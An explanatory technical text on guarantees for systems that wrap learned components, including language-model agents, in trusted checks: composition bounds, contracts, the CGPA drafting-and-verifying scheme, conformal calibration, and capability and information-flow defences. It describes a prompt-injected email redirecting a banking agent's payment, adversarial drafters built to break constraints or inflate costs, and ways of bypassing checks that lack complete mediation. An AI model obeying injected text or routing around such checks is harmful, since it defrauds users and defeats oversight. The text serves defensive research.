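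A shield also prevents only the harms listed in its specification. Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per liter, but its switching rule guards only against levels below 4. An adversary could cause harmfully high blood glucose by withholding all insulin, and this would never trigger the backup. If the designers also forbade levels above 11, turning off the pump would no longer be a safe backup, because glucose could then rise past the limit. They would need a verified controller that could choose doses itself. Each added harm can shrink the safe set, and there may be no controller that can avoid all of them.

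## Guarantees when several components are connected

A shield or fallback protects one learned component, but systems often connect several. Proving a limit for each component does not prove one for the whole system, because one component's decision can change the problem the next must solve.

Suppose a shop delivers orders from several warehouses. A packing planner predicts how long each warehouse will take to pack an order and picks the fastest. A route planner then predicts the traffic and picks the fastest route from there. Warehouse A would pack the order in 10 minutes, but the fastest route to the customer takes 50. Warehouse B would pack it in 12 minutes, and the fastest route takes 18. With exact predictions, the packing planner picks A and the route planner picks the 50-minute route. Both planners are perfectly consistent, yet the order takes 60 minutes when it could have taken 30.

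The route planner's ratio compares its route only with other routes from warehouse A, so it doesn't reflect the poor choice of warehouse. Zhao and colleagues give simple sufficient conditions for component guarantees to limit the cost of a whole system, but they don't present these as a general theory.

### Costs that add up

In the shop, the total time is the packing time plus the driving time. When component costs add up like this, the condition is that

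OPT_system ≥ β · (OPT₁ + OPT₂ + …)

for some β between 0 and 1, where each OPT on the right is the optimum for the problem that the component actually receives. If every component's ratio is at most *r*, the system's ratio is at most *r*/β.

For this order, the planners' own optima are 10 and 50 minutes and the system's optimum is 30, so β is 1/2. If both planners have a robustness of 2, the order takes at most 120 minutes, or 4 times the system's optimum. With exact predictions, the bound is 2 times that optimum, the same ratio as in the example.

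Ten components with a robustness of 2 would also have a system bound of 4 if β were 1/2, because the component ratios do not multiply. The hard part is proving a value of β that holds for every order and every choice of warehouse, which the planners' own theorems do not provide.

Additive constants need separate treatment because they accumulate. If ten caches are each allowed 200 extra misses, the system is allowed 2,000. Each component's bound must also hold regardless of what happened earlier in the run. GUARD's bound does not meet this condition if another component can observe the cache and adapt its requests.

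### Chains

In a chain, each component prepares the problem for the next, and only the last component's performance counts. Suppose the shop packs orders overnight, so only the drive time matters. The nearest warehouse is 20 minutes from the customer, but the packing planner can choose one that is 60 minutes away by the best route, which triples the route planner's optimum. If the route planner has a robustness of 2, the drive takes at most 120 minutes, 6 times as long as the best route from the nearest warehouse.

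For longer chains, Zhao and colleagues' bound is

cost ≤ *r* · *d*₁ · *d*₂ · … · OPT₁,

where *r* is the robustness of the last component, OPT₁ is the optimum for the original problem, and each *d* limits how much the optimum can grow from one component's problem to the next. The robustness of the earlier components does not appear. A packing planner that always finds the fastest packing may still choose a distant warehouse, and even a perfect route planner then leaves a bound of 3.

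Ratios multiply when a component's guarantee is relative to the cost of the solution it receives. For example, some scheduling algorithms use predictions to split jobs among several machines, and a separate algorithm then assigns each job to a single machine. If the split schedule costs at most 1.5 times the optimum and the assignment at most doubles the cost, the final schedule costs at most 3 times the optimum. Even if the split schedule is perfect, the bound is still 2 times the optimum. The ratios can be multiplied only if the assignment algorithm's guarantee covers the kind of split schedule that the predictions produce.

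### Tracing errors along a chain

Sometimes a component's output serves only as a prediction for the next component and does not change the problem that the next component has to solve. Suppose a weather model feeds a snow model, which forecasts the length of the season for a skier who follows Kumar and colleagues' rule with λ = 1/2. She never pays more than 3 times the optimum, however wrong either model is. To prove a better bound for small errors, she needs to know how errors grow between the weather model's output and the snow model's forecast.

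Zhao and colleagues' condition requires a measure of distance between outputs, and a constant *L* such that changing one component's output by one unit changes the next one's input by at most *L* units. Then

error in the next input ≤ *L* · (error in the output) + any new error at the connection.

Suppose the weather model's output is off by 2 units, *L* is 3, and each connection adds an error of 1. The snow model's input is then off by at most 7. If the snow model passes this error on unchanged, the skier's forecast is off by at most 22 days. When the optimum is 100, her smoothness bound rises from 1.5 to 1.83. If *L* were 1/2, the error would never exceed 2 and the bound would be 1.53.

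A useful *L* may not exist. With *B* = 100, the skier's rule buys on day 200 if the forecast is 99 days and on day 50 if it is 100. If another component used the purchase day as its input, a one-day error in the forecast could become a 150-day error in that input. For components that exchange ordinary text, there is no standard measure of distance between messages.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures experimentally how each language-model agent in a pipeline responds to erroneous inputs, then combines the measurements along the pipeline's connections to predict how far errors will spread. These predictions are estimates rather than limits, because an agent may respond differently to an untested error.

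### The price of predictions

Competitive ratios usually leave out the cost of obtaining predictions. Zhao and colleagues propose charging an amount κ for each call to the predictor, in the same units as the algorithm's cost. On an input where the algorithm makes *T* calls, its ratio then rises by κ*T*/OPT. For example, if the optimal cost is 100, 50 calls at one unit each add 0.5 to the ratio. Because the optimum is not charged for predictions, an algorithm that is charged for them can never have a consistency of exactly 1.

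Even if each call to a predictor has a small overhead, the calls can add up when the optimum is small. Suppose a cache receives a million requests, the optimum is 10,000 misses, and each prediction counts as a hundredth of a miss. Calling the predictor at every request then adds the equivalent of 10,000 misses, which raises the competitive ratio by 1. *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Caching* (2022) matched the performance of earlier algorithms in experiments while querying the predictor on only about 11% of requests, which would add 0.11 here. The worst-case ratio of its algorithm is still of order log *k*, where *k* is the cache size.

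A predictor that shares a machine with the work it is meant to speed up takes time from that work, so a fixed penalty per call models it poorly. *SkipPredict* (2024), a study of job scheduling, analyzes both an external penalty for predictions and a version in which the server computes them itself, using time it could have spent on jobs. Its policy combines a lightweight forecast of whether a job is short or long with a more resource-intensive forecast of the job's length. An adversarial predictor could also never return an answer, so the trusted core has to limit the number of calls and set a timer for each.

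### When decisions change the data

Decisions based on predictions can change the data used for later predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts congestion on a road. Drivers then avoid the road, so the prediction proves wrong.

Feedback can also hide an error. Suppose a bakery could sell 100 loaves a day but forecasts demand for 80 and bakes only 80. It sells them all, so its records show a perfect forecast, and a model trained on those records will keep predicting 80. If the owner used the same records to set a trust parameter, she would conclude that she could trust the model more.

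A smoothness bound still holds in such cases, but it does not limit how much the system's own decisions can increase the prediction error. Robustness covers bad predictions whatever their cause, but it takes the requests as given. If slow service drives away half of a shop's customers, the competitive ratio compares the algorithm with the optimum only on the customers who remain, so it does not count the ones who left.

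*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models data that shift partly because of the learner's decisions and partly because of outside causes, such as seasons or market forces. Zhao and colleagues note that the general theory of such feedback does not by itself guarantee consistency or robustness. They describe a similar loop in language models, where errors can return when a system stores a model's outputs and later uses them as training data or context.

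### Assume-guarantee contracts

Formal verification offers a way to connect components without comparing their optima. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the simplest rule for two components, *M*₁ and *M*₂. The combined system has a property *P* if

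- *M*₁ ensures *P* in any system that satisfies the assumption *A*, and
- *M*₂ always satisfies *A*.

If the packing planner guaranteed a warehouse within 25 minutes of the customer by the shortest route, and the route planner guaranteed at most twice the shortest driving time, every drive would take at most 50 minutes. The route planner can guarantee a maximum in minutes only by assuming a limit on the shortest driving time, and the packing planner's guarantee ensures that this assumption holds.

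When *M*₂ is a neural network, proving that it satisfies *A* may be impossible, but a monitor can check *A* while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues study an airplane that has to stay within 8 meters of a taxiway's center line and within 35 degrees of its direction. A network estimates the plane's position from camera images, and a controller steers by the estimates. The researchers let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed the least restrictive assumption about them that keeps the plane safe. The resulting monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and plane.

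In this model, the plane starts at a known position and each steering command moves it in a fixed way, so the monitor can track the plane without the camera and detect any estimate that would lead to a dangerous command. This protects against errors in the vision system, but the guarantee depends on the model of the plane's motion. The probability that the network violates the assumption at some point tends to 1 as the run gets longer, so the designers also need a safe response, such as stopping the plane.

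Two components may each rely on the other's guarantee. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two programs. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, the other copies *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. The first program guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0, because the first program to change its variable from 0 would break its guarantee while the other variable was still 0.

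The same programs also guarantee that each variable eventually becomes 1 if the other does, but when they run together, neither variable ever becomes 1. This guarantee is a liveness property, so the argument about the first violation does not apply. Circular contracts are therefore more reliable for safety properties than for progress. Abadi and Lamport make the safety argument work by requiring each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Maier (2003), in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete*, shows that any circular rule of this kind that never approves a faulty system must fail to prove some correct systems correct.

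Contracts also miss harms that nobody has specified for the system as a whole. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither could alone. For example, an agent that can read customer records but not send messages could leak them by passing them to an agent that can only send messages. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. Those steps were not necessarily harmful, but checking each ability separately would miss any that were. If designers have a complete list of which abilities enable which others, they can compute everything the combined agents could do.

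### Pipelines of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to write contracts for agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that issues refunds. Its contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorization, and guarantees that refunds stay within the authorized limit. If the service mistakenly authorized $5,000 instead of $50, the agent could pay out $5,000 without breaking its guarantee. For chains of security controls, *CONTINUITY* (2026) requires that an earlier control or a trusted starting point establish whatever each control relies on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying systems of several agents.

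Many pipelines instead rely on one agent to review another's work. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The writer reports that Boeing's cost of goods rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion, and the reviewer approves the text as well reasoned. The reviewer has no source documents, so it can only check whether the text is internally consistent. Adding reviewers would not solve this problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that copies of the last agent cannot correct an error they all receive from upstream.

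Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the agents they check. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks, with one agent handing its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If each agent fails on 39% of tasks, this overlap means that both fail on about 37% of tasks, compared with 15% if their failures were independent. Using different models reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing models from different companies brought no significant further reduction.

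Shared failures are less of a problem in a chain where every agent has to succeed. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the chain would succeed 32% of the time if their failures were independent, and more often if their successes tend to coincide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in agents playing games, where multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated the success rate of all but the shortest runs. But without an assumption about how failures are related, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

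Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow this range by measuring how often agents succeed together. For one four-stage pipeline, data on single stages and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%. The guarantee is statistical and covers only the models, tasks and connections they tested.

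## Language-model proposals checked by a trusted solver

Language-model agents exchange text, and the theorems about predictions do not apply directly to text. Dallot and colleagues point out that a designer must decide what a prediction represents, and how many different predictions are possible, before designing an algorithm to use it. This decision affects what the algorithm can guarantee. In line search, for example, three kinds of prediction lead to three different optimal results.

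Suppose a language model advises a household to charge its battery a little overnight and save the power for the evening. There is no standard way to measure how far this advice is from the best plan. An adapter, a program that converts text into an object of a fixed type, could turn the advice into a list of 24 numbers, each giving the power to charge or discharge in one hour. The designer can then define an error, such as the extra cost of following the list instead of the best plan.

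The adapter may misread the text. Zhao and colleagues argue that a guarantee still holds after the conversion only if it allows for arbitrary outputs or a check enforces the theorem's assumptions. A robustness bound allows for arbitrary outputs, because the designer can treat the model and the adapter as one learned component that may produce any list. A consistency bound guarantees a benefit only when the list is right, and no theorem about lists can show that a particular model will produce good ones.

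Zhao and colleagues found no such proof for any language model. They describe a study whose proofs assume a predictor that can recognize the most frequent items in a data stream. The study then tested ChatGPT and Gemini as the predictor, but the trials do not show that either model meets this assumption on every stream.

### Stated confidence

A system could prompt a language model to state its confidence in each proposal and rely on the proposal accordingly. The stated confidence works as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that proposals given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

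In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and give a probability for each. Its probabilities implied about 54 solutions on the 87 problems suitable for the test, but it found nine. The probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems than for predicting how many the model would solve. It solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the others.

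The gap is smaller on easier questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two were about as well calibrated as a human tester, but five scored worse than guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence.

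Other signals have similar limits. Zhao and colleagues note that the probability a model assigns to a sequence of words is not the probability that its answer is correct, and that agreement among repeated answers shows only that the model is self-consistent. Good calibration in tests would not give a worst-case guarantee, because an adversary that replaced the model could state full confidence in every bad answer.

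### Drafting, checking and deferring

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance (CGPA), in which a trusted core checks the model's actions without using the model's confidence. The method resembles speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several words and a larger one checks them in a single pass.

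CGPA's fallback is a trusted solver, a conventional optimization program. Used alone, the solver computes a plan at every step, carries out the first action, then plans again. This is reliable but slow, so CGPA tries to use the solver less often:

1. The learned component drafts the next few actions.
2. A verifier simulates them in order and cuts the draft at the first action that would break a constraint.
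3. A value test finds the longest remaining draft whose cost is acceptable, and the core carries it out.
4. If no draft passes, the solver supplies one action, which the verifier also checks. The learned component then drafts again.

The value test is necessary because a safe plan can be wasteful. Let V(*s*) be the cost of letting the solver run from state *s* to the end, and let V̂(*s*) be a fast estimate of it. A draft that costs *g* and leads from *s* to *s′* passes if

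*g* + V̂(*s′*) ≤ V̂(*s*) + τ · |V̂(*s*)|,

where τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Suppose the estimate for the rest of the day is 100 cents and τ is 4%. Four drafted actions cost 20 cents and lead to a state with an estimate of 83. The total of 103 is within the limit of 104, so the core carries out all four. If the final estimate were 85, the total would be 105, and the core would look for a shorter draft.

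The tolerance works like a trust parameter, except that a larger τ means more trust. In the battery tests, raising it from 1% to 20% increased the share of solver calls avoided from 46% to 83%, but also raised the typical cost from slightly below the solver's to 21% above it.

### The safety proposition

Zhou and colleagues assume that, in every state the system can reach, the solver returns an action that the verifier accepts. Their safety proposition is that, under this assumption, every action CGPA carries out satisfies the constraints, whatever the learned component proposes. This follows because the core carries out a drafted action only after the verifier has accepted it, and otherwise uses the solver's action, which the verifier has also accepted.

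This argument does not use the value estimate, so errors in the estimate cannot cause a violation. Zhou and colleagues also show why an estimate cannot replace the verifier. If the core tested feasibility using a score that might be slightly wrong, it could accept a forbidden action whose true score was just below the threshold.

### The cost bound

The second guarantee compares the cost of a run with what the solver would have spent alone. Suppose the estimate V̂ is never off by more than ε at the start or end of an accepted draft. If the core accepts *m* drafts, and V₁ to V_*m* are the true values of V where they start, then

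extra cost ≤ τ · (V₁ + … + V_*m*) + (2 + τ) · ε · *m*.

The published bound has another term for the solver's own steps, which is zero as long as the solver acts as V assumes.

With exact estimates, each accepted draft costs at most the fall in V plus an allowance of τV. Over the whole run, the falls in V add up to the cost of using the solver alone, so only the allowances can add to that cost. An inexact estimate can be off by ε at both the start and the end of a draft, and can inflate the allowance by τε. Errors at states in the middle of a draft do not matter because the test does not use the estimates there.

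Suppose the solver alone would spend 100 cents in a day, τ is 4%, ε is 1 cent, and the core accepts three drafts that start when V is 100, 60 and 30. The allowances add up to 7.6 cents and the estimation errors add at most 6.1, so the day costs at most 113.7 cents.

The total excess can therefore be more than 4% even with a tolerance of 4%, and the learned component can influence the total by changing the number of drafts. If V falls evenly over 24 hours, six drafts of four actions each allow about 26 cents of extra cost, while 24 drafts of one action each allow about 99 cents. An adversary could aim for the larger figure by following each barely acceptable action with an impossible one.

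The bound is relative to the solver, which may be far from optimal. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to draft battery plans for one season and tested it on 18 days from a different part of the year. CGPA cost less than the solver alone on 15 of those days. The solver replanned after every step, and committing to several actions at once sometimes worked better.

### Experiments with language models

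In the main test, six language models with no special training each controlled a household battery for 50 simulated days. The prompt contained the battery's charge, the permitted actions, the limits, a short forecast, and instructions to return a list of actions in a fixed format. A simple parser extracted the list. If it found none, the solver acted instead, so a badly formatted answer could only waste time.

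| Model | Direct runs that broke a constraint | Extra cost of direct runs | CGPA runs that broke a constraint | Extra cost with CGPA | Solver calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42% | 0% | 6.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 6.1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 3.2% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 9.4% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | Not comparable | 0% | 2.0% | 53% |
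| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | Not comparable | 0% | 3.2% | 67% |

The 12-billion-parameter model broke constraints in 98% of direct runs and in none of its runs with CGPA. The larger models did not consistently save more solver calls. The savings depended on how many of a model's proposed actions passed the checks.

In a separate test with forecast-based drafts, the core with only the verifier accepted every draft and spent 44.5% more than the solver. Adding the value test, which uses a learned value estimate, reduced the excess to 0.6%, and the core still avoided 60% of solver calls.

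The second task, unit commitment, is deciding which power plants to switch on and off over 48 time steps. The solver took many seconds for each decision, while Qwen3-8B drafted one in about a quarter of a second. CGPA with this model was on average 2.96 times as fast as the solver alone over 50 runs, at 2.1% extra cost. A few very fast runs raise that average, and the total time for all 50 runs fell by a factor of 2.02. The largest extra cost in any run was 15.5%.

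Much of this gain did not require a language model. A drafter that always proposed leaving the plants as they were cut the total time by a factor of 1.79. With both drafters at the same tolerance τ, Qwen3-8B's advantage over this rule was 13% when τ was 15% and about 3% when τ was 4%.

Zhou and colleagues also built an adversary that was given the verifier, the value estimates, the solver and the system's dynamics, and that proposed the actions that would break constraints most severely. It caused a violation in every direct run on both tasks, but in no run with CGPA. The core rejected all its drafts, so the solver had to produce every action and the speedup disappeared.

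Another adversary proposed only permitted actions and tried to raise costs. On unit commitment, with no limit on what it could spend, it pushed the cost of accepted drafts above the nominal allowance without breaking a constraint. Those drafts had passed the value test, so the excess must have come from errors in the value estimates. The cost bound is therefore of little use unless ε is known at the states an adversary chooses.

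### Conformal calibration

Zhou and colleagues measure ε by conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a limit on its next one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure. The designer collects *n* cases that played no part in training and gives each a score that grows with the model's error. To allow a failure rate of α, the designer sorts the scores and takes as the threshold the one at position

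(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its score exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces a high threshold. The 10% is an average over all cases, and the failure rate may be much higher for a particular kind of case.

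The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Correia and Louizos (2025) write in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that exchangeability is hard to verify and that practical data often violate it. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that updating an agent after calibration can break exchangeability, and that an adversary who chooses new cases after seeing the calibration data always breaks it.

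CGPA's calibration has this problem because Zhou and colleagues calibrated V̂ on states that the solver had visited, but accepted drafts can lead to others. Even a non-adversarial drafter introduces bias, because the core searches for the longest draft whose final state has a low enough estimated cost, which favors states whose cost is underestimated.

The number of states in a run also matters. A 24-hour run has up to 25 states where an accepted draft may start or end, so for the cost bound to hold with 90% confidence, the failure rate at each state can be at most 0.4%. With the 408 calibration states used for the battery, the threshold would have to be the largest calibration score. For 95% confidence, the method would need at least 499 calibration states. The published tests used failure rates of 10% and 20% per state, which add up to more than 100% over 25 states and so give no guarantee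 for a whole run, even if the states are exchangeable.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the bias that comes from choosing among policies after looking at their estimated risks. They start with a safe policy and use data from it to limit how much more likely a new policy can be than the safe one to take any action. Suppose the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy would take it 30% of the time. If the limit is a factor of 5, the action's weight falls from 30% to 5% before rescaling.

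This method keeps the expected loss below a level the user chooses, provided the environment does not change and some technical conditions hold. It needs the exact probability of each action under both policies, which an arbitrary learned component may not supply. With a limit of 5%, one action in 20 may still break a constraint.

CGPA uses calibration only to limit costs. If the calibration is wrong, the household may pay more for electricity than the bound, but the safety proposition still holds.

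### What the safety claim assumes

The verifier needs a correct prediction of how the system will respond. In Zhou and colleagues' model, each action leads to exactly one next state. A real household's demand may differ from the forecast, so a draft that passes at noon could break the limit on grid power at three o'clock. The core could check each action again just before carrying it out, but the solver would still need a safe alternative ready if the check failed.

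The assumption that the solver always has a safe answer plays the same role as a shield's safe set. Suppose a household may draw at most 5 kilowatts from the grid and will need 7 in the evening. A draft that empties the battery in the afternoon breaks no constraint at the time, but it leaves no permitted action in the evening. The designers must prove that the system can never reach such a state or make the verifier reject drafts that lead there. The test with the most destructive adversary does not show whether the system can reach such a state, because the core carried out none of the adversary's actions.

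The constraints also have to be exact. Zhou and colleagues found no violations in 100 battery runs when they added errors of up to 20% of the state range to the verifier's forecasts of the next state. But their argument about inexact scores shows that such errors can let a forbidden action through.

Often there is no exact constraint to check. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses conformal methods to limit the risk of harmful text. A second model, the guardrail, checks the text as the language model writes it, and the system goes back and rewrites flagged passages. The bound applies only to risk as the guardrail scores it, so it does not count harmful text that the guardrail scores as safe.

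### Adapting reliance on a language model

An exact verifier can be much more reliable than a learned judge. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Of its first 100 plans, 40 were valid. When a symbolic validator checked the plans and GPT-4 revised the ones it rejected, the number rose to 88. When GPT-4 judged plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. The validator would protect a robot equally well from a model newer than GPT-4, because it accepts only plans that follow the rules and reach the goal.

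Samani and Atkeson recommend a mechanism of this kind for errors that matter even when they are rare. For other errors, or where no such mechanism exists, they propose adjusting how much a system relies on a language model as evidence about the model's performance accumulates. The system can consult the model less often, give its answers less weight, check more of them, or limit the options it can choose from.

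KnowNo is a robot planner that uses conformal calibration to decide when to ask for help. A language model scores several possible next actions, and the robot keeps those above a calibrated threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. This limits how often the robot fails, as long as its instructions resemble the calibration examples. An adversary that controlled the scores could put only a harmful action above the threshold, and the robot would carry it out without asking.

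Such estimates need continual checking. Samani and Atkeson warn that a system that stops checking a model's plans will not detect when they get worse.

A system can adjust how much it relies on the model while keeping the verifier in place. CGPA could request fewer drafts from a model whose proposals rarely pass, which would save the time an adversary now wastes. It would still have to request a draft occasionally to detect whether the model had improved.

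## Tool-using agents behind verified permission checks

CGPA can check a battery plan because its designers have exact limits on charge and power, and a solver that can take over. AI agents usually do less well-defined work. An agent is a language model that a program called the harness runs in a loop. The model proposes a tool call, such as reading an inbox or sending money. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. Even when nobody can define a correct result for the whole task, a trusted core can check each call before it takes effect.

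Text that an agent reads can redirect it, which security researchers call prompt injection, because the model receives its user's instructions and the data it fetches as one stream of text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two example runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's data. In both runs, a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account the supplier has used before. In the other, an email contains the instruction to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. The final tool call, which sends the money, is not enough on its own to show which run is the attack.

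Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, argue that filters that search incoming text for malicious instructions guarantee nothing and that each one invites a new evasion. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, instead assume that the attack succeeds and the model does whatever the text tells it to do, and ask what the model could still do. This treats the model as a learned component that may output anything, so the guarantee depends entirely on the limits on its tool calls.

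### Capabilities, labels and complete mediation

A capability is an unforgeable token that a program must hold to perform a certain kind of action. The token also specifies the limits on that action. For example, if a payment capability names three accounts, an agent holding it cannot pay a fourth, regardless of what the agent has read.

An information-flow label travels with a piece of data and records something about its origin, such as whether it is secret or untrusted. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result takes on all their restrictions. A payment order with a trusted amount and an untrusted account number is therefore untrusted.

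Designers want these labels to ensure noninterference. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, every result labeled trusted must be the same in both. Likewise, changing a secret must not change anything public. If a system has this property and its payment tool accepts only trusted orders, the text of an email cannot change which account the agent pays.

Like shields, capabilities and labels need complete mediation, which means that every effect must pass through the trusted core. An agent can bypass a check on the payment tool if it can also contact the bank from a script that the core does not monitor.

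### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, use what the programmer Simon Willison named the dual-LLM pattern. As Garby and colleagues describe it, a privileged model plans the task and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but can only return values.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program. For the payment, the program might open the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and send the money. An email cannot add a step, because the privileged model writes the program before anything opens the email, but it can still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels the extracted number untrusted, and the payment tool rejects it. If the program instead takes the number from a supplier register that the designers have labeled trusted, the payment goes through.

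FIDES uses a fixed loop instead of generated code and has a proof that the loop satisfies noninterference with any set of tools. Its secrecy guarantee is weaker, because it tracks copied secrets but not decisions that depend on them. CaMeL can run programs of any structure but has no comparable theorem.

Progent uses rules on tool calls instead of labels. A rule might permit payments only to listed accounts and only up to $500. This rule would stop the attack in the example, but someone has to list the accounts in advance, because a rule that checks a single call cannot depend on where the account number came from. Progent can also have a language model write rules during the run, and ordinary code enforces them. The guarantee then depends on that second model too, because an adversary that replaced it could write rules that permit everything.

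### A noninterference theorem for every program

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus is a small programming language whose interpreter makes the calls to the language model. Every value and every conversation with the model has a label. Once an untrusted email enters a conversation, the model's later responses are labelled untrusted, including any code in them. A program can copy a conversation, add the email to the copy and then discard the copy, so programmers can build the dual-LLM pattern or another arrangement themselves.

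A machine-checked proof in Lean shows that every program in the language, including those the model writes during the run, satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem is probabilistic because a model's responses vary from run to run. It is also termination-insensitive, which means hidden data may affect whether a program finishes. A program that stops at a failed label check counts as unfinished.

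Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that a program finishes with visible outcome *q* for two different values of a secret. The theorem guarantees that some distribution with a total of at most 1 is at least as large as both, which is the same as

Σ max(μ(*q*), ν(*q*)) ≤ 1.

Suppose an agent reports "paid" 50% of the time and "not paid" 40% of the time with one secret, and 40% and 30% of the time with another. Otherwise, it stops early. The theorem allows this difference because the higher probabilities for each report add up to 90%, which is within the limit of 100%. It does not allow an agent to always report "paid" with one secret and always report "not paid" with the other, since the sum would be 200%. If the program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average chance of not finishing, which is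 20% here.

The theorem covers any model whose responses depend only on the conversation it receives. An adversary could choose those responses freely, as long as it carried no information from one conversation to another. The proof would no longer apply if the company running the model let it share memory between conversations.

Strict noninterference also rules out legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. The language therefore has an operation, endorse, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot leak secrets, but an endorsed account number can still be false. A program can limit that risk by endorsing only a choice from a fixed list. With a list of eight suppliers, an email can influence the payment by at most three bits. It could make the agent pay the wrong supplier, but not anyone who isn't on the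 list.

### Quotas, tokens and side effects

Labels do not limit how many times an agent may act. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds quotas, approvals and designated lookups. Its main example is an agent that emails a report, but the same rules suit the payment. The policy could permit a single payment, only to the account returned by a particular lookup in the supplier register, so the agent could not substitute an account number from an email. The core counts a call against the quota before the tool runs, and the call still counts if the tool fails, so a retry after a timeout cannot pay the bill twice. The policy can also require a reviewer's approval, which covers one exact call and expires with it.

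Quotas make permissions harder to maintain. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, with the core always charging the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover both files, deleting A uses up the first permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, although it could delete A a second time. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes. Of 51 revisions they wrote as tests, it approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. But its approval is not evidence that a revision is safe, because it also approves changes that break no workflow but give the agent more permission, such as an increase in the number of reports it may send.

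L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues developed at Amazon, relies on capabilities. A human grants the agent permissions, and the harness creates one token for each when the agent starts. Any tool that touches files, the network or another program takes a token as an argument, and code that omits the token does not compile. The agent can write new tools for itself, but those tools can use only the tokens the agent already has. It can also create subagents, whose permissions cannot exceed its own. In the payment example, the agent could give the email to a subagent with no tokens and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. Each reply would carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence from the email.

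Coding agents pose a different problem, because the text of a shell command may not reveal what it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds its outgoing network traffic. It translates what it observes into abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading, and checks them against a policy. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a status report, but blocks the same command after the agent copies a confidential file into the report, because the confidential label moves with the data. A similar policy could stop a script from contacting the bank after it had read an untrusted email.

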